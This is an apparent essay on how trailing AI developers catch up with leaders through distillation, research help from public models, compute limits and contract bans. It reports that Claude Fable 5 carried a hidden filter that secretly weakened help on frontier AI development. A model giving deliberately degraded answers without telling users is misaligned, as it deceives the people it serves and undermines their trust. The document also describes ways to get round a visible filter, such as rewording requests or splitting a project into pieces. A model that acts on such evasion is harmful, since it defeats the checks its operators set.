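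overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, the factor would still be only 2. A commenter on the forum LessWrong makes much the same point in a discussion of Thomas Kwa's essay on Anthropic's productivity. The limit rises only when AI takes over some of the other half, such as choosing and interpreting experiments.

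### Whether a follower gets the same benefit

These figures describe leaders, which have several advantages over a follower that uses public models. Leaders can use a new model before outsiders can, as The Rundown AI points out. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert estimates that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached the public more than two months after Anthropic finished training it. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October. If outsiders get equally good agents two months late, their rate would be about 39% when OpenAI's is 46%. A follower with that delay loses some of the benefit but keeps most of it.

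Cost is a bigger obstacle. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, though OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. These figures agree with Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A follower with 100 researchers who each used $2,400 a day would pay $60 million over 250 working days, roughly two to four times what Alibaba's three months of distillation would have cost at list prices. A follower could spend much less and still get a lot of help, because the first few bug fixes are probably worth more than the hundredth experiment of the week.

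OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and at least half said they would give up 40% or more of their team's staff to have such agents for three months. They didn't have to make that trade, but their answers suggest that losing access to strong agents would hurt a developer.

Johnston and colleagues found that adoption of Codex, OpenAI's agent, was lower and more uneven among the company's customers than among its staff. But customers may be catching up in the size of the tasks they give it. The share of individual customers who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

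Tests of public models avoid some of these problems, because a follower can use exactly the models tested. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined public models on skills that matter for AI research. Its full title adds that these skills are "getting harder to measure", partly because models now pass nearly all of some existing tests. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes a commentator on a Claude system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities and risks. According to the commentator, the model scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's AI research tests, and heavy users inside the company estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x.

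The commentator suspected that these estimates were inflated, and a reply rejected them outright. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's agents are far better, but people may still be poor judges of how much time the agents save them.

No published study has measured how much faster a follower works with a leader's public model. A follower with good engineers can probably get much of the benefit that the leader gets in coding, debugging and monitoring runs, because agents do this work with the follower's own files and logs. It will get less help with choosing ideas, where models are weakest and the leader's private records matter most. Compute may also limit the follower, since OpenAI says compute constrains research even at its scale.

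### Claude Fable 5 and hidden limits on research help

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to stop rivals from getting this kind of help. It released Fable 5 with filters for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a request set off a filter, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The launch announcement described these filters in some detail.

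It left out a fourth filter, which appeared only in the model's 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the passage. The filter applied to requests for help with frontier language-model development. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user.

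The system card mentioned several ways to do this. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before Fable received it. It could push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while Fable wrote, a technique called steering. Or it could switch on a small set of extra weights trained to weaken this kind of help.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If 0.1% of organisations received all of the weakened replies and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get worse answers. If each sent ten times the average, which is plausible for AI developers, the share would be about 3%.

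Researchers noticed the passage within hours and reacted angrily. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to change how the restriction worked, but kept the restriction itself. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Requests caught by the filter would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other three areas, and software that used the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

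### Anthropic's reasons

The system card gave two reasons for limiting this kind of help. Anthropic feared it would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Unlike a written ban, a technical limit would hold back the companies most willing to break those terms.

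The first reason depends on Claude being useful enough to speed up its own development. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. It says that with enough compute, this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people, but that it has not reached that point. A company that believes it may be heading toward recursive self-improvement has an obvious reason not to sell rivals the same help.

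After the backlash, Anthropic also cited national security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A spokesperson said that the US and its allies are ahead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the company didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips. This explanation fits what current agents are good at fairly well, since kernel writing is easy to check automatically, and Chinese companies need a lot of it.

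*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the filter. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter to find out what triggers it, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. An invisible filter, it said, could be narrower, with very few mistaken interventions, and so allowed an earlier release.

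The essay on silent safeguards had offered part of this as a guess. Many automated attacks on a model's safeguards send thousands of slightly different prompts and learn from which ones the filter blocks. An attacker learns much less if the model answers every prompt but gives worse answers to some. But the essay also raises the question of why, in that case, Anthropic had not hidden its filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater.

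### The case against the restriction

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had its policy backwards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, reproduces the argument. A company that wants to slow down self-improving AI and has the best model should stop using that model for its own frontier research, while everyone else keeps access to it. Howard reasoned that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", and that this would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Anthropic was instead using its best model for frontier research and weakening it for others, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance would grow. (Howard doesn't personally want to slow self-improvement down, and would prefer to open it up to as many people as possible.)

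The claim about the frontier is too strong. A follower close behind could use the leader's model to catch up with the leader and overtake it, which would move the frontier forward. The leader could also keep improving its model without the model's help. Under Howard's rule, progress would probably slow but wouldn't stop.

If a model speeds up research and only its owner can use it fully, the owner's private lead tends to grow. How fast depends on what else the followers can use. Suppose the best model doubles a developer's pace. If only the leader had it and the followers had no speed-up, the leader would gain a month of work on them every month, measured at the old pace. If the followers could get a speed-up of 1.6 from the next-best model, the leader would gain only about 12 days a month.

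In June, followers could still use Opus 4.8, OpenAI's and Google's models, and open-weight models. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune that Fable performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models, so the restriction probably deprived blocked followers of a useful improvement but left them with a good deal of help.

Other critics doubted that safety was the real motive. Lambert saw the hidden filter as an attempt to entrench Anthropic's market position, because it took a different form from the company's other safety measures. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it lent weight to the view that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. The policy makes catching up harder whatever the motive. Commercial and safety motives both favour it, so it is impossible to tell from the policy which mattered more to Anthropic.

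### Telling frontier development from other research

Many of the people who objected were not building competitors to Claude. The filter has to classify a request by its content, and a safety researcher often needs the same code as a rival company. For example, an academic group may want to test whether removing dangerous material from pretraining data makes a model safer. To do so, it has to build a pretraining pipeline, which is the first item on Anthropic's list of examples. The number of chips might reveal that a request comes from a frontier developer, but an engineer there can leave that number out or test the code on a small cluster first.

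The essay's author asked many friends in safety research whether their work would set off the filter. Almost none could tell, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. Secrecy therefore does harm beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who works near the boundary has to wonder whether a poor answer is deliberate. Users also can't report mistaken interventions they never see. According to the essay, such reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more accurate.

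Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would suffer too. His claim goes further than the system card, which was aimed at building large language models, but an overcautious filter could still catch some of the disease research.

The visible version has its own drawbacks. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter. One commenter on the essay reported that Fable had already switched to Opus 4.8 during work on a possible mathematical error in a published machine learning paper. The commenter thought the work was high quality and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This suggests that a mistaken fallback often does little harm, but also that rivals would lose little from the fallback on many tasks.

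Commenters disagreed about whether the hidden version would have fooled a serious follower. One expected Chinese companies to recognise the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another replied that a company that had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research might not know what was missing. How easily a follower would notice probably depends on the task. It can time a kernel, so it would soon suspect something if Fable's kernels were slower than those from Opus 4.8. A mediocre suggestion for the next experiment is much harder to recognise as deliberately weakened.

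Now that the filter is visible, a follower knows which requests it catches and can reword them, divide a project into harmless-looking pieces or accept the answer from Opus 4.8. The filter is therefore likely to slow a determined company less than the hidden version would have, and to inconvenience honest researchers more often. Lambert had asked why Anthropic did not use a visible filter. After the change, he praised the company for acting quickly but thought it had not fully repaired the lost trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

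If Anthropic keeps its promise of visibility in later models, such as Fable 5.2, users can check whether the restriction still applies by asking for help with a pretraining pipeline and seeing which model answers. Anthropic says terms against building competing systems are standard across the industry. A technical limit at one company hinders followers much less than an industry-wide limit would, because a follower that can't get help from Claude can ask another developer's model.

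## What still requires large amounts of compute

A follower that buys answers and advice from a leader's model still has to train its own model, test its own ideas and serve its own customers. All of this takes chips, and most followers have far fewer than the leaders.

### The size of the shortage

Chinese developers are the clearest case of followers with limited compute, because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips from them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

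Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, and 8,000 older chips.

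Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have a capacity of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for site capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the projection and the trend both hold, Horinger will have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by then.

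Chinese developers also own Nvidia chips and can rent or smuggle more, so the compute at one site doesn't show how much a whole company can use. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the US has roughly ten times China's total compute capacity. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a Chinese follower has about a tenth as much compute as its US competitors.

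### Pretraining a base model

The compute needed to train a model on text is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek pretrained its base model on about 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1's training as a whole.

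Distillation uses far less text than pretraining. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models came to about 4 billion tokens. Training a model of R1's size on them once would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, 1/3,700 of what R1's pretraining took. So distillation takes almost no extra compute for a company that already has a good base model, but a company without one gains little from it.

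Having the leader's model write a follower's entire pretraining set of 20 trillion tokens would cost $500 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens. The follower would still need the chips to train on all of that text. Mixing a much smaller amount of text from that model into the later part of pretraining is affordable and gives post-training a better start, but it hardly changes the amount of compute needed.

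Distillation lets a follower get more capability from a smaller base model, which takes less compute to pretrain. This works better for mathematical skill than for factual knowledge.

Research advice saves pretraining compute mainly by preventing waste. If a follower loses a fifth of its chip time to crashes and faulty data, perfect advice on those problems could save at most that fifth. Faster kernels save some more compute.

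Open-weight releases save followers the most compute. A follower that starts from someone else's base model can skip pretraining, but it then depends on what others choose to release.

### Why reinforcement learning resists copying

*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes three phases in each step of reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights. The next step begins with the adjusted model. A typical step for a model with 32 billion weights uses about 8,000 answers.

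Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model changes with every update, so it has to generate new attempts instead of reusing old ones, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a student model solves equations well but often drops a minus sign in the last line. Its own attempts contain this mistake, and the low reward for them makes the mistake rarer. The teacher never drops the sign, so its attempts contain no such mistake to penalise. Once the student stops making the mistake, its old attempts are of little use, and only new ones will reveal its next weakness.

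A follower could try to correct for the difference between the two models by giving each of the teacher's attempts a weight:

w = q(y) / p(y)

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student would write the whole attempt y. Each is the product of the probabilities of every token in the attempt. If the student gives each token just 1% less probability than the teacher does, an attempt of 1,000 tokens gets a weight w of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and has almost no effect on training. The follower usually can't calculate w, because the strongest models' APIs don't return p.

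So the student has to write its own attempts, and this takes most of the compute. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation took at least half of the training time for a model with 1.5 billion weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can use 70% of the computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and predicts that this share will grow as models take on longer agentic tasks.

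*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the compute used to train two small models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or 2,472 including failed runs. All the other training stages together took 327. In the main round of reinforcement learning, generating the models' own attempts took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. Excluding failed runs, generating attempts took roughly 70% of the project's total computing time. However, the project continued pretraining existing models, and pretraining them from scratch would have taken far more compute than the whole project used.

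Having the leader's model grade the attempts saves almost no compute, because grading uses very little to begin with. In an earlier, shorter round of the Cantonese project, computing the rewards for 150 steps took about 11 seconds in total (0.003 hours).

### A starting point, or rented compute

Distilled data mainly serves as a starting point for reinforcement learning, and a follower can manage without that data. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the model's reasoning was harder to read.

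A follower that lost access to Claude could start in other ways. It could have its own model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the correct attempts, which takes more compute. Or it could pay experts to write out solutions, as Western developers do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has plenty of suitable experts, but they are slower and much more expensive than an API.

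*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* found that the early part of reinforcement learning contributed a disproportionately large share of the final improvement, at least in a small model. A distilled starting point may therefore provide much of the gain while saving only a small part of the compute. Later steps can also require more compute, because the model's answers tend to get longer as it learns to reason.

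After the start, progress depends on the follower building its own wide variety of training tasks, checkers that the model can't trick, and software that can handle attempts written by a slightly outdated version of the model. Losing access to a leader's model would therefore probably delay this stage more than it would weaken the eventual result.

Lambert agrees that another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts. But he points out in Interconnects that a Chinese developer may have more money than it can spend on scarce research chips. It can buy synthetic data through an API, in effect renting compute, and keep its own chips for work it can't outsource. Lambert thinks getting access to a "banned" API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

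These two views are compatible. The size of the effect depends on how much of its own compute the follower would otherwise have spent on synthetic data. If that share is 20%, buying all the data elsewhere leaves 25% more compute for everything else. That is a worthwhile gain, but it only reduces a tenfold compute shortage to an eightfold one.

Researchers have found ways to reuse another model's attempts to some extent. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) does so for diffusion language models, which gradually fill in a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. For each prompt, the student still generated four of the six attempts itself, while the other two came from an outside model and were prepared in advance. This reduced the total time on one set each of number puzzles and maths problems, but increased it on Sudoku, where preparing the outside attempts took longer.

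### Research experiments

Most of the compute that AI developers pay for goes into experiments, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. This is partly because a change that improves a small model may not help a large one, so developers have to test it at several sizes before risking a full run.

Distillation does little to reduce the compute a follower needs for experiments, because a teacher model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it. Research advice helps more, because it can help a follower avoid pointless experiments and fix bugs before they ruin good ones.

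Advice could also help a follower learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number of experiments a developer can run as

E = x × R / K

where R is its research compute and K is the compute it uses to train its finished models. The factor x measures how well small experiments stand in for full-size ones. If R equals K, the developer can run one full-size experiment. If an experiment at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000 and the developer can run a thousand.

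### Can advice make up for missing chips?

Advice from a public model is a kind of research labour, and both leaders and followers can use it. Whether it narrows the gap between them depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula in which output is

Y = (0.5 Lʳ + 0.5 Cʳ)^(1/r)

Here L is research labour, C is compute, and r sets how well one can replace the other. When r is close to 1, extra researchers can almost fully make up for missing chips. When r is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on whichever of the two is scarcer.

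The numbers in this example are invented. The leader has research labour L = 1 and compute C = 1, so its output is 1. The follower has the same labour but a tenth of the compute, so C = 0.1. A new public model then multiplies the research labour of both by ten.

| Value of r | Labour replaces compute | Follower's output relative to the leader's, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | with difficulty | 0.18 | 0.11 |
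| close to 0 | moderately well | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | easily | 0.43 | 0.70 |

With r = −1, the leader's output rises from 1 to 1.82, because it has enough chips to test many of the new ideas. The follower's output rises only from 0.18 to 0.20, because a shortage of chips was already limiting it. With r = 0.5, the leader's output grows a little over fourfold and the follower's grows sevenfold. So equal advice narrows the relative gap only if labour substitutes easily for compute.

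A tenfold increase in labour is a lot of help. If the model only doubles everyone's labour, the follower's relative output falls from 0.18 to 0.14 in the first case and rises from 0.43 to 0.51 in the last.

The assumption that both sides get equal help favours the follower. RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees and points out that a country's compute determines how many it can run. A follower that uses a leader's API runs them on the leader's chips, but it has to pay for them and may lose access. A follower that runs an open-weight model has to use its own chips. Even with r = 0.5, where labour easily replaces compute, a tenfold increase in the leader's labour means the follower needs nearly a sixfold increase to keep its relative position. If the follower's labour only triples, its relative output falls from 0.43 to 0.24.

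The kind of advice also matters. Faster kernels and better ways to learn from small experiments make existing compute go further. Suppose the public model multiplies C by ten for both sides and leaves L unchanged. With r = −1, the follower's relative output rises from 0.18 to 0.55, because the model eases the follower's worst shortage, which is compute, while the leader is already running short of labour. With r = 0.5, relative output falls from 0.43 to 0.23. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, a follower should therefore ask a public model for efficient code before new ideas.

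### Attempts to measure the substitution

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − r). The three values of r in the table give σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. When σ is above 1, an equal increase in labour for the leader and the follower narrows the gap between them.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's baseline model gives a σ of 2.58. With that value, the follower's relative output in the illustration would rise from 0.46 to 0.77.

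Their second model uses the number of near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, labour cannot replace experiments at all. If C counts near-full-size experiments, the follower's relative output therefore stays at 0.10 whatever advice it gets, and the leader gains nothing from the extra labour either.

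The two models differ in how they explain companies' large purchases of compute. An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both results. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and a company buys four times as much of it per researcher, σ is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. But if the company's models also need eight times as much compute as before, a full-size experiment costs four times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only half as many per researcher. Since the number of experiments per researcher halved when their relative price quadrupled, σ is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

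The second model seems more realistic if developers have to test ideas near full size, and the baseline if small experiments are usually enough. The choice also affects how short of compute the follower is. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can run just as many experiments at its own full size if its models are a tenth as large. But it learns what works in smaller models, which may not be what it needs to catch up.

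Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out or changed.

| Data | σ, baseline model | σ, near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

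They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row is an exception for the baseline model. The elasticity there is 0.89, which is below 1, so equal advice would slightly widen the gap, lowering the follower's relative output from 0.29 to 0.25, though the margin of error includes 1. The baseline result therefore depends a good deal on how one calculates the price of compute.

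A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Their method uses only changes over time, so getting the fraction wrong would matter little if the true fraction were constant. But assuming a constant fraction also implies that the number of near-full-size experiments, one of the two inputs in the second model, never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's finding that companies now spend most of their compute on experiments makes the assumption of a constant third look doubtful.

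*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests better ways to measure substitution between labour and compute. Ideally, a developer would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

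The survey might not distinguish well between values of r. For a company that starts with L = 1 and C = 1, the formula predicts that doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33% when r is −1, 41% when r is close to 0, and 46% when r is 0.5. Few managers could guess that precisely. The differences would be much larger with ten times as many researchers, when output would be 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times as high, but no manager has experienced such an increase.

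It is still unclear whether getting the same research advice as the leader helps a follower with few chips catch up or leaves it further behind. The advice is most likely to help it catch up on work that needs few experiments, such as fixing bugs and rewriting code.

### Serving users

A developer needs compute for as long as people use its model, and chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. Distillation and research advice don't provide chips, but distillation can reduce the compute each answer takes. Epoch AI writes that, judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. If a follower could match its large model with a student that used a quarter of the weights for each token, the same chips could serve roughly four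 times as many people. However, OpenAI had full access to its own teacher, and its mini models still do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially of factual recall.

A follower can also release its weights and let others serve the model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. This frees the Chinese developer's own chips, but the developer may earn little from these users and doesn't see their requests, which it could have used as training prompts.

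Falling costs also ease the shortage. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

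At a decline of 13-fold a year, the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold in about 11 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget for running models could therefore afford, after about a year, the performance the leader can afford today. The cost falls faster when a level is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

These are the prices of using a model, so they don't show that training one has become cheaper at the same rate. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, also pointed out that prices may have fallen partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. The leader benefits from cheaper AI too, since it can use the savings to run larger models or more agents while the follower uses them to reach a level the leader has already passed.

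### How much efficiency a follower can gain

Epoch AI examined three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to use it more efficiently. The developer can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, mainly through distillation. Only its own innovations can take it past the leaders, because the other two ways give it what the leaders already have. Catching up is still useful, since a follower that is close behind needs a smaller innovation to overtake.

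Whichever way it chooses, the follower has to gain more than the leaders do to catch up, because a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to innovate, and DeepSeek has invented several influential ways to save compute. A leader may also be more cautious with risky ideas, because it loses more when a training run fails. But leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster than the followers.

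Followers can sometimes copy methods quickly. A small academic team used limited public information to build a program similar to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team's program scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against 90.2% for the original. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower that learns a new method still has to run its own training, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

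Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three for a follower because it helps the side with less compute more. It compared Qwen models distilled from R1 with ordinary models that had similar scores. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute for their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less for their scores on the maths test MATH. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the skill being tested. As broader evidence, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens.

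Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, but probably not by a factor of ten. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on R1's text alone, not on its full probabilities as Epoch AI says, so the results are closer to what an outside follower can achieve than Epoch AI assumed. The students did have R1's complete reasoning, though.

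The estimate describes the compute needed to approach a level that the teacher model has already reached. If distillation reduces that compute by two-thirds, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can approach that level roughly as easily as if it had a third of the leader's compute and no distillation. It still has only a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments that could produce something new.

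## Contract terms and laws against training competitors

Distillation requires little money and few chips, so a leader that sells access to its model has good reason to forbid it. The large US developers all do so in their contracts. How much these bans slow followers depends on the consequences of breaking them, and so far developers have done little more than close violators' accounts.

### What the contracts forbid

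Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business use of Claude, including the API. A customer may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", for example by training a competing model, or help anyone else build one. Because training is only one example, the ban also covers research advice. A follower whose engineers have Claude repair their pretraining code breaks the terms even if they never train on its replies. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies the same clause to customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

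The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids using a model's output to develop competing AI models. Output includes code, so this probably also applies to a follower that has OpenAI's coding agent write its training software, though Anthropic's wording is clearer. OpenAI allows for a "Permitted Exception". In its *Business terms* (2023), the exceptions included models that mainly classify or organise data.

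Google (2026) has a wider ban in its general terms, which took effect on 30 July. These terms classify using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop any machine learning model as abuse, even one that wouldn't compete with Gemini. Read literally, the ban covers a shopkeeper who trains a spam filter on Gemini's answers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) ban only the development of competing models. Google's service-specific terms override its general ones where they conflict, so the shopkeeper could argue that training the spam filter is allowed if the answers come from the API.

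Elon Musk's xAI now sells Grok through a company called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit business customers from training any AI system on Grok's outputs unless their order form allows it. This is one of the broadest bans on training, although Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The clause does not stop customers from using Grok for research advice.

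| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, general terms | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the ban covers | Competing ones | Competing ones | Any machine learning model | Any AI system, unless the order form allows it |
| Forbidden act | Using Claude to build them | Using outputs to develop them | Using AI-generated content to develop them | Training them on outputs |
| Does it cover research advice? | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
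| Most a customer could owe | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, unlimited for wilful misconduct | No stated limit | 12 months' fees, unlimited for fraud or wilful misconduct |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration | Arbitration | California courts | Texas courts |

It is hard to tell what counts as competing with a model that can write, program, search and analyse data. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use Claude's outputs to train tools such as text summarisers and anomaly detectors, but not general-purpose chatbots. The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", although that is the obvious way to train a summarising tool on Claude's summaries. A small company that wants to comply would have to ask Anthropic which uses are allowed.

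### What open-weight licences allow

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, and said others may distil it. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict training on outputs.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta allowed this under certain conditions. Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". DeepSeek seems to have broken the naming rule within months, when it distilled R1 into a Llama 3.1 model and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which does not begin with "Llama". Meta does not appear to have objected.

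A developer can also release a model's weights openly but restrict how its outputs are used. xAI lets anyone download Grok 2, but the licence forbids using the model's outputs to train other general-purpose models.

A follower that obeys the rules can therefore still find good teacher models, though they are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones.

### Suing for breach of contract

As of early December 2026, no US developer appears to have sued a follower over distillation. Henderson and Lemley (2025) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had asked a court for money or an order to stop. In February 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that nobody had taken action against any of the smaller model builders. OpenAI does not seem to have brought a claim even against xAI,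 despite Musk's admission.

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, because the customer agreed to the ban on training competitors. The main legal obstacle in the US is that courts enforce contracts under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's answers, a contract that stops people from reusing them may amount to a private copyright, which states can't create.

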